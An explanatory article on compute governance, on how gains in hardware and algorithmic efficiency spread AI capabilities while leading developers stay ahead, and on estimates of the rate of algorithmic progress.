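# Algorithmic efficiency, the falling cost of AI misuse, and what compute governance can still do

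## Training compute and the idea of governing AI through it

Compute is the computation that goes into training or running an AI model, together with the hardware that supplies it. A leading developer runs tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months to train one language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and then needs many more chips to answer users. For most of the past decade, the models that took the most compute were also the most capable, so several governments now try to steer AI through the supply, location or use of computing power. This approach is called compute governance. Engineers, however, keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

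### From arithmetic to a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units carries a number called a weight or parameter, and training is the search for good weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. With text, the task is usually to predict the next word. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong guess, and over time the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming. Post-training includes fine-tuning, where the model trains further on a narrower set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, where a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training has usually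 taken much less compute than pre-training, though models that reason at length need more of it.

Inference is running a model after it has been trained. For example, when someone asks for a travel plan, the model produces one using what it learned in training.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. It counts total work. (Chip makers quote a speed, FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with it.) For language models there is a standard rule of thumb, which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use for their estimates:

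training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads in training. The factor of six counts roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Running one copy of the model takes far less compute, because inference needs only the two prediction operations per parameter, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The training run involves as much arithmetic as generating six trillion tokens.

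Serving a billion users takes compute too. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from company disclosures that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. Epoch AI also estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs, which are what people usually mean by a model's training compute.

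### Why more compute has given better models

Performance improves with compute in regular patterns called scaling laws. As a developer increases parameters, data and compute together, the model's error at its training task tends to fall along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. A developer can therefore forecast much of the improvement from a bigger run before paying for it.

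Users care little about a model's error at predicting the next word, so it matters whether the pattern carries over to harder tests. Mertens and colleagues collected scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of general ability, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how strongly the scores were associated with training compute, release date and developer. Ten times more compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Among the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Across all 809, it explained only 32% of the variation, and much of the rest depended on who trained the model and how. These are correlations, and the firms with the most chips also tend to hire the best engineers, so a regression can only partly separate the two effects. But better engineering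 can't easily account for the frontier result, because the compute used for the top-scoring models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, far more than any estimated gain in technique.

A model's abilities are harder to forecast than its error. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once users prompted them to work step by step. They also report that since January 2025 more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer at inference. Bigger pre-training runs still help, but their size now explains less of what a model can do than it did in 2023.

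Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the design of the network and the procedure that trains it). All three have advanced quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about 5 times a year and training data 2.5 times, while better algorithms reduce the compute that a given result requires. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures to November 2026, gives the same rate of compute growth for language models since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown roughly 10,000 times over the whole period. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 600 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter example above.

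Developers increased training compute by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. The cost of training has grown too, by about 3.5 times a year. Frontier models are those among the most capable in existence at a given date. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of training one at around $500 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

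### Two ways that training gets cheaper

If operations grow fivefold a year and costs only 3.5-fold, each operation must be getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips, meaning the number of operations that a dollar of hardware or rented computing buys, has risen 49% a year since 2023. That accounts for roughly the whole gap between the two growth rates. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 does roughly 200 times the work, or about 37 times as much per dollar.

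The other way is to need fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a given number of FLOP. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is called algorithmic progress, even when it comes from better data.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model hardware and algorithms as two steps between investment and performance. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h represents the hardware. That budget yields a performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the algorithms. They call the combined function, p = f_a(f_h(i)), compute efficiency, meaning the performance that a dollar of training buys. Either step can improve without the other, and the savings multiply. If a chip doubles the operations per dollar and a method halves the operations needed, the cost of reaching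 the same performance falls to a quarter.

Their illustration is an image classifier. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used as a standard test of computer vision. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a classifier to 93% accuracy on it, and in 2021 it cost $5. The prices come from the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), which has them as $1,112.6 and $4.6. (The Index calls this a factor of 223, though the two prices work out nearer to 240.)

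The earlier price comes from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition to train models quickly and cheaply, and the entries show that the price fell for several reasons. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) describes an opening entry that ran for ten days on eight Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud and cost $1,112.64. By April 2018 Google had done the job in under nine hours for $58.53, using its own specialised chip. A newer version of the training software had made the run 1.4 times faster on the same chip with the same network design. Google then switched to a network found by an automated search, which lowered the price to $49.30. Another team, fast.ai, stayed with Nvidia chips and paid $72.50, starting with low-resolution images and raising the resolution during training.

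The price fell about 23-fold within months, then only about another tenfold over the next three years. The opening entry clearly had inefficiencies that could be removed only once. The example illustrates very well how hardware, software and design each lower the cost, but it is a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate of decline.

### Why policymakers chose chips

A government that wants to know who is building the most capable models, or to stop somebody from building one, could try to control any of the inputs, but most of them are hard to control. Algorithms and data are information, and once someone has published a method, anybody can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is a file that its owner can post online or a thief can steal. Skilled people are hard to count, and civil liberties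 rightly limit a state's control over where they work.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base the fullest case for compute governance so far on the fact that chips are physical objects. They argue that large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in an industrial building with a conspicuous power supply. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two users can't have the same capacity at the same time. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and measure what each can do.

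The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. When Sastry and colleagues were writing, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

Later figures mostly support them. Epoch AI was able to estimate the world's stock of AI chips from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and put it at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent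 the rest, so a rule that binds a few cloud companies would cover a good part of frontier AI development. But a count of chips doesn't show what they are computing. Data centre owners would have to monitor their customers' work and report on it, and the customers may reasonably object.

The law deals with most products by punishing harmful use, but Sastry and colleagues argue that the use of AI is harder to monitor than its development. A single copy of a model runs on so little compute that nobody can reliably find it, and a thief or a hostile state will not report what it is doing. Some harms also spread well beyond the computer where they began, as a design for a new pathogen would. This argument is strong where the harm is catastrophic and much weaker for ordinary misuse. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit and recommend compute controls only for risks where a penalty after the event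 would come too late.

### Seeing, allocating, enforcing

Sastry and colleagues name three things a government can do with compute. The first is to track who has it and how they use it. Cloud companies could report very large training jobs and check who their customers are, much as banks do, and an international registry could record where AI chips go.

Governments can also allocate compute by influencing who gets it and for what purpose. The US National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computing they could not otherwise afford. Export controls restrict access instead, as when the United States prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips that matter most for AI in October 2022.

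Enforcement, the last of the three, covers responses to broken rules. A mild response is for a cloud company to cut off a customer who ignores a safety requirement. Other proposals would build the rules into the hardware. A chip might connect at high speed to only a few others, so that nobody could build a giant cluster from such chips, or it might stop working when its digital licence expires. The most speculative idea is a shared switch that would start the riskiest training runs only if several parties agreed, rather like the locks on nuclear weapons.

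Some of this exists and some of it is little more than a sketch, and the nineteen co-authors disagree about which parts would be desirable. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of them, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that several co-authors worked at OpenAI and call a reader's suspicion about this "healthy". They also warn that reporting rules can leak trade secrets, that a remote off-switch is a target for hackers, and that central control of compute would suit an authoritarian government very well. Their main safeguard is to exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, so the system deliberately doesn't cover what people can do with a small amount of compute.

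Such a system needs a training-compute threshold, which is a number of training FLOP above which legal duties or limits apply to a model or its developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to notify the government of training runs above it and share the results of their safety tests.

Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance works best when a capability takes a great many operations, those operations are expensive, and they have to run in a large data centre. They added that long-run trends were slowly weakening all three conditions. When they published, no publicly known model had been trained with as many as 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 has since gone well past that, and a later model will match Grok 4 with less training compute. This raises the question of what compute governance can still do if the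 same capability needs less compute each year.

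## How efficiency gains widen access while the leaders stay ahead

Better chips and methods make training cheaper, so a capability that needed an enormous data centre last year can become available to developers with an ordinary one this year. The owners of enormous data centres get the same improvements and can apply them to far more hardware. In a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, Pilz and colleagues therefore argue that dangerous capabilities will spread but the largest developers will stay ahead. If they are right, oversight of a few big companies can catch new dangers when they first appear, but can't contain them for long.

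### One curve that moves in two directions

Their argument starts from the formula for compute efficiency, with the date t added:

p = f_a(f_h(i, t), t)

As before, i is the investment in dollars, f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. Performance improves with more investment, and it also improves over time as chips and algorithms get better. Performance is a measurable quantity, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is a task the model can do as a result, such as writing working code.

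A developer who spends the same amount next year gets more operations, and more out of each operation, so performance rises. On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, this performance effect shifts the whole curve upwards. A developer who only wants last year's performance can now reach it with a smaller budget, so the curve also shifts to the left. This is the access effect. The two effects always occur together because they are the same shift measured along different axes.

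Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, first drew the distinction, for data rather than compute. They examined the intuition that methods that learn from fewer examples would expose data-rich companies to competition, and concluded that it was only partly right. In their model, a developer with d examples gets performance f(d), and a more efficient method changes this to f(g(d)), where g(d) is always greater than d. One simple case is g(d) = a × d, where d examples give the performance that previously required a × d.

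If a new method triples what each operation can accomplish, a company with 10,000 times as much compute as a hobbyist still has 10,000 times as much afterwards. Whether that ratio still matters as much depends on what people want the models for.

### Capability X

Pilz and colleagues use a hypothetical Capability X, which a model gains once its performance passes some level, to show how the two effects play out over time. They compare three kinds of developer. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, can afford a serious training run but isn't trying to lead. The third is an individual or small academic group with very little to spend.

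At first, nobody can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can do it first, then the secondary actor, whose budget hasn't changed, and eventually the individual. But in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of the paper, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the secondary actor has X.

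The critical period is the time between when a leading developer first reaches a capability and when many others can use it. During this time, a government can still deal with a handful of companies, and defenders can prepare. The useful part of the period may be shorter because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, without rigorous testing some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after the public has the model. A long critical period also has a drawback. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) describes a similar "governance window" and warns that it lets a small group accumulate power while nobody else has the technology.

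The expectation that large investors will reach dangerous capabilities first also assumes that those capabilities depend on general performance, which takes a lot of compute. That is probably true of most dangerous capabilities, but not all. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took. Someone building a specialised biological tool on that scale could reach a harmful capability before any large investor did, and there would then be no critical period.

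### How quickly the price falls

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million in compute when it first appears. Hardware price-performance doubles every two years, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year, and better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of 3 a year. Together they cut the cost by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If g_h and g_a are the yearly factors for hardware and algorithms, the time for the cost to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

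T = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(g_h × g_a)

This gives about 3.2 years until the capability costs $1 million, which many companies could pay, and about 6.4 years until it costs $10,000, which many individuals could pay. If algorithms instead become 10 times as efficient each year, the waits fall to about 1.7 and 3.5 years.

| Years since the capability appeared | Cost if algorithms improve 3× a year | Cost if algorithms improve 10× a year | What the leader's $100 million is worth at the original prices (3× a year) |
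|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $5.6 million | $500,000 | $1.8 billion |
| 4 | $309,000 | $2,500 | $32 billion |
| 6 | $17,000 | $12.50 | $583 billion |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress. Using Epoch AI's more recent figure for hardware improvement, 49% a year, brings the $1 million date forward by little more than a month. The table covers only the compute for one successful run. Data, skilled engineers and failed attempts also cost money, so it is unrealistic to expect a $12.50 training run to replace a $100 million one.

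The cost of matching GPT-2, an early language model, has followed this pattern more slowly. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and by January 2026 he could beat its average score on 22 tests with a three-hour run that cost about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the wait in the example until $1 million is enough would be about 5 years instead of 3.2. However, this is a single small model, and a small company could have afforded to train GPT-2 from the beginning.

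The last column of the table shows the performance effect. After 3.2 years, the leader's unchanged budget buys 100 times as much effective compute, which would have cost $10 billion at the original prices. Mertens and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of exam scores. If that association held here, a leader who started at 50% would score about 83% by the time the original capability cost $1 million, and about 96% by the time it cost $10,000. At that point, the individual would have just reached 50%.

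### Relaxing the assumptions

Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, and developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. They know that none of these assumptions is true, and the ways reality differs from them don't all change the results in the same direction.

The leaders' budgets are rising. In the worked example, a leader who increased spending 3.5 times a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend for frontier training, would have more than 5,000 times its original effective compute after 3.2 years, compared with 100 times on a constant budget. Rising budgets also delay wider access to the newest capabilities, which cost more at the start. Each tenfold increase in the starting cost adds about 1.6 years to the wait. A capability that first appears in a $500 million training run, roughly the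 cost the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for current frontier models, takes 4.3 years to reach $1 million.

This growth may not last. The same report warns that companies could cut their investment sharply if revenue disappoints, which would bring spending closer to the constant budgets of the simple model. Followers can raise their budgets too. Someone who starts with $1 million and doubles the budget every year reaches the $100 million capability in about 2.2 years rather than 3.2.

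Developers also probably don't have equal access to improvements. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, then said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues think their internal teams probably get them earlier and at lower prices than outside customers. Mertens and colleagues have some evidence that techniques specific to one company contributed about as much as progress shared by the whole field to large reductions in the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest test score. If outsiders got only half of the algorithmic gain in the worked example (in multiplicative terms, 1.7 times a year rather than 3), they would wait 5.1 years for a $1 million version.

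An article in Just Security argued that large clusters are still valuable despite the efficient models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could apply the same gains to far more chips. Many people had taken DeepSeek's models as evidence that large clusters had lost their value. The article also noted that some Chinese companies share their advances openly while the leading American ones keep theirs private. So the leaders can learn from the followers more easily than the followers can learn from them.

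The assumption that people must train their own models is the most obviously wrong. Many people use advanced models through a developer's website or programming interface, where the developer can still refuse a request or close an account. The developer permanently gives up that control if it releases the model's weights, and loses it if someone steals them. In either case, the critical period ends at once for anyone who gets the weights, however much the model cost to train. The waits in the table therefore apply to someone who must train a model from scratch using the leader's methods, and they are longer if the leader keeps those methods secret.

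### When "good enough" is enough

Even a growing lead in compute can lose its value. Compute has diminishing returns, and Gundlach and colleagues worked out what this implies for a race between a frontier developer and a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit equally from better hardware (1.4 times a year) and algorithms (2.8 times), but the frontier developer's spending also grows about 3.6 times a year. Each model's avoidable error falls as a power of its effective compute, so the gap between them is

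ΔL = A(C_meek)^(−α) − A(C_frontier)^(−α)

where A is a constant and α, in their main version, is 0.155. At first the frontier developer pulls away. But its error can't fall below the floor that every model faces, and the meek developer keeps getting closer to the same floor. With these numbers the gap peaks after about 3.3 years, and by year ten it is less than half its peak. A different published scaling law, with a much smaller α, puts the peak at about a decade. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its date.

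Evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models at a fixed low price per word were catching up with the best models overall. When they held model size fixed instead, as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, showed that whether the gap between the meek and frontier developers closes depends on the measure. If the measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no upper limit, the gap normally lasts, unless the measure grows extraordinarily slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm).

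In the worked example, the leader scores 96% on the exam when the individual reaches 50%. After another 6.4 years, with both budgets unchanged, the individual scores 96% and the leader 99.8%. The leader's advantage has shrunk from 46 percentage points to 4, but it is unchanged in log-odds.

The right measure depends on the use. Chess computers keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone already beats the world champion, so somebody who just wants to beat humans gains nothing from a supercomputer. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Some ceilings are technical, because the system has already learned everything about the task that its data contains. Others are practical, because further improvement no longer helps anyone. For example, a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed set of commands doesn't benefit from knowing rarer words. A ceiling limits the performance effect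 but not the access effect, so everyone else catches up with the leaders.

Wider access makes misuse easier even when the leaders stay ahead, because much of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold. It therefore matters far more who has passed the threshold than who is furthest beyond it. If a cloned voice already convinces the person who picks up the phone, a more lifelike one adds very little. The leader may have a voice generator ten times better, but that doesn't protect anyone from a fraudster who doesn't need it. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about models that can automate a phishing campaign or help a user reproduce a known software flaw.

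However, a system that scores near the top of a scale can still have a lot of room to improve. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system whose success rate on a task rises from 99% to 99.9%. It then completes an average of 999 tasks before its first failure, rather than 99. The difference matters most for long jobs. If every step must succeed, a model with a 1% error rate at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, while a model with a 0.1% error rate has an even chance of finishing a 693-step job.

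Harms can be roughly sorted by how much failure they tolerate. Someone who sends thousands of separate messages can accept a high failure rate, so an old, cheap model is good enough. The leader's advantage lasts longer for harms that require hundreds of correct steps in a row with no chance to start again, because the best model available still helps with those. Scale complicates this sorting, since a larger budget lets even a crude fraud reach more victims and do more damage.

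### When a stronger model is no defence

The spread of AI capabilities would worry governments less if the leading developers could always protect everyone else. Having better models lets them do this only if defence isn't much harder than attack. For example, by the time a criminal can train a model that finds software flaws, the leaders may already have used a better one to fix them. Pilz and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and add that leaders can also run many more copies of their models than a small attacker can, which helps even near a performance ceiling.

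The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. An older definition in security studies expresses it as a ratio: if a state must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this ratio needn't stay the same when both sides spend more. They define it instead as a function of the defender's investment D:

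R(D) = D / A*

where A* is the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of expected success. A higher R means an easier attack. In the $3 million example R is one third, but at $10 million of defences it could be something quite different.

When attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, more searching helps the attackers at first and the defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides search independently, and defenders fix whatever they find. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers end up with about 9 they can use. If each finds 50%, attackers have 25, but at 90% they have 9 again, and at 99% about one. Cheaper AI increases the searching on both sides, and defenders benefit greatly if they have the leader's better model. If they find 90% of the flaws while attackers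 find 50%, attackers are left with only about 5.

This hopeful result depends on software having a limited number of flaws and on defenders fixing them. Real software gains new flaws as it changes, and many organisations are slow to repair the old ones. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the debate about the balance between attack and defence mostly fits well-defended companies such as Google and leaves out most others. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. A better defensive model doesn't help a company that hasn't installed the updates. Such companies have got away with weak security partly because attacks took skilled human labour and there were more vulnerable targets than skilled attackers. AI makes each attack cheaper, so more of these companies become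 worth attacking.

In some fields even a diligent defender may lose. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The attacker needs only one agent that works, while the defender has to find a safe treatment, produce it and get it to patients in time. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise doubt that missile defence would reach the later phase of their pattern, which favours the defender. A defence can also be technically possible but unacceptable. For example, protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages.

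For harms that favour the attacker this strongly, staying ahead mainly lets the leader learn what a capability can do before most others have it, and warn a government. Its next model may not contain the damage once the capability spreads. Heim and Pilz therefore want governments to watch for such capabilities and prepare in advance to delay their spread, including by tightening control over access to compute. In the worked example, a government that waited until the capability appeared would have between 1.7 and 3.2 years before the cost of the training run fell to $1 million, or less if somebody released or stole the weights.

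## How fast training becomes more efficient

The waits in the worked example depend mainly on how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves, and were calculated for improvements of 3-fold and 10-fold a year. Published estimates range more widely, from under 2-fold to about 60-fold a year. Some of the disagreement is noise, but researchers have also used the same name for different quantities.

Many studies give a halving time instead of a yearly factor. If the compute needed halves every h months, it falls each year by a factor of

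g = 2^(12/h)

If the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every 8 months, training becomes about 2.8 times as efficient each year, which most people round to 3. With a halving time of 2 months, it becomes 64 times as efficient each year.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match the capabilities of an existing model. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better techniques rather than more compute. Aaron Scher draws this distinction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI.

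Catch-up progress is easier to measure because researchers need only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, they need to know how good a model trained with today's compute and older methods would be. Companies rarely train such a model because it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training efficiency may improve at different rates for leaders and followers. Followers can train on the outputs of the stronger model that reached a capability first, and they know that the capability is achievable, so they may improve faster than the leaders did. But if extra compute helps less and less at the frontier, the leaders may depend on better techniques even more than the followers do.

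For misuse, the catch-up rate usually matters more than the frontier rate, because it determines how soon someone with a small budget can train a model good enough to do harm. The frontier rate helps determine when the leading developers reach the next dangerous capability. The two rates can differ greatly, so an estimate of one can be badly wrong for the other.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

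The most direct way to estimate catch-up progress is to pick a level of performance and list the models that reached it, keeping only those that needed less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The rate of progress is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of their training compute against their release dates.

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute it took to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that started the current boom in neural networks. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

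The method suited this case because researchers used the same test for the whole period. Most tests become too easy for language models within a year or two, and developers often keep their training compute secret, so a trend line for language models may be based on only a few data points.

Scher applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. The compute figures came from Epoch AI and the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher fitted a separate line at each of twelve score levels. The median slope was 16 times a year. An average weighted toward the levels with more data was 57, which Scher rounds to 60. When Scher kept only the models whose compute Epoch AI was confident about, the median was 13 and the weighted average was 47.

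As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

The individual slopes are much less reassuring, ranging from 2 times a year to 30,000. The highest came from a score level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less training compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than the score required, not because training methods had improved that much in a week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an even more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed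 about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

One critic argued that Scher's result depended on two such extravagant models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

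Errors in the data are harder to deal with, because the method selects for them. If someone underestimates a model's training compute, that model looks unusually efficient and helps set the line. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated an efficiency gain of about 200 times a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models. Even with perfect data, the result depends heavily on which models are included. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached a modest score on their exam-style test. Over roughly two years, it shrank 50-fold among the major developers (about 7 times a year) and nearly 8,000-fold once they included small developers (about 90 times a year).

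Ho, Denain and colleagues tried the same method with a broader measure of capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks could be compared. In ten overlapping bands of capability, the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They describe these direct comparisons as "quite unreliable" and use them only to check their main estimate.

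### Fitting an equation instead

The other approach uses every model with adequate data, including those that set no record. The researcher assumes an equation that relates performance to compute and time, then finds the values that fit best. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used one of this form:

L = E + (A / N^α) e^(−at) + (B / D^β) e^(−ct)

L is the model's error at predicting text, N and D are its numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the years since a starting date. E is the error that no model can avoid. The two exponential terms represent better techniques, so L falls as t grows, even if N and D stay the same. A year of progress helps as much as multiplying the training data by e^(c/β), so the estimated rate of progress depends on both β, the effect of data, and c, the effect of time.

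The paper fitted the equation to more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard text collections. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, which is the source of the familiar figure that efficiency triples each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or an efficiency gain of about 1.5 to 64 times a year.

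The equation also assumes, unrealistically, that all developers have equally good techniques at any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill shows how this can distort the result. Suppose that the developers with the best techniques also use the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the equation has no term for differences between developers, so the fit attributes the whole advantage to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The error goes the other way if developers with the best techniques use only a modest amount of data because that is enough to lead the market.

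Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between techniques and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. (The exact sizes depend on how much Whitfill assumed that techniques vary.)

We can't tell from theory which case is real, but Whitfill offers one clue. When researchers train models of different sizes with the same techniques, so that this bias can't arise, they find a β of about 0.37. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found about 0.04. If bias explains the whole difference, their rate is about nine times too fast. The correction applies to the exponent, so a gain of 3 times a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13 times a year.

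That would change the conclusion completely, but Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the low β to the scale of the models in their data. A later estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker was again about 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. The criticism justifies very wide error bars, but it isn't strong evidence for a rate as low as 1.13.

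Ho, Denain and colleagues found a partial way around the problem. Their equation is simpler:

C = k ln F + q

If the quality of training techniques, q, rises by Δq in a year, the training compute (in FLOP) needed to reach a given capability on the combined scale falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k), where k measures the benefit of extra compute. The estimate of k uses only families of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Techniques hardly vary within such a family, so their effect can't be mistaken for that of compute. With k = 0.168 and Δq = 0.297, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

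The weakness is that the researchers had only three usable model families, all Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two families imply 4 or 5 times a year, and the third implies 20. When they instead estimated k from all models with known compute, they got 2.7. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20. The same team therefore got central estimates of roughly 3, 6, 10 and 20 from essentially the same data, all using defensible methods.

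Their equation also applies to the frontier, where the best models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year. Better techniques would have supplied about 0.3 points of that with no extra compute, or a little over half. Mertens and colleagues found instead that extra compute alone could explain the whole rise in the top score on their test. The top model at the end of their period was GPT-4.5, which used a great deal of compute even by OpenAI's standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its successor GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks, probably with less training compute. The frontier can evidently advance without a bigger training run, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of its progress comes from technique.

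### What the scores and compute figures leave out

Both methods rely on benchmarks, and developers can train a model to do well on the tests used to judge it. Measured efficiency then improves faster than usefulness. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published results with those on which they had not. Models looked slightly more capable on the first group, by about a sixth of a year's progress, but the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that tuning for particular tests doesn't explain most of the gain, though the comparison used only 19 benchmarks.

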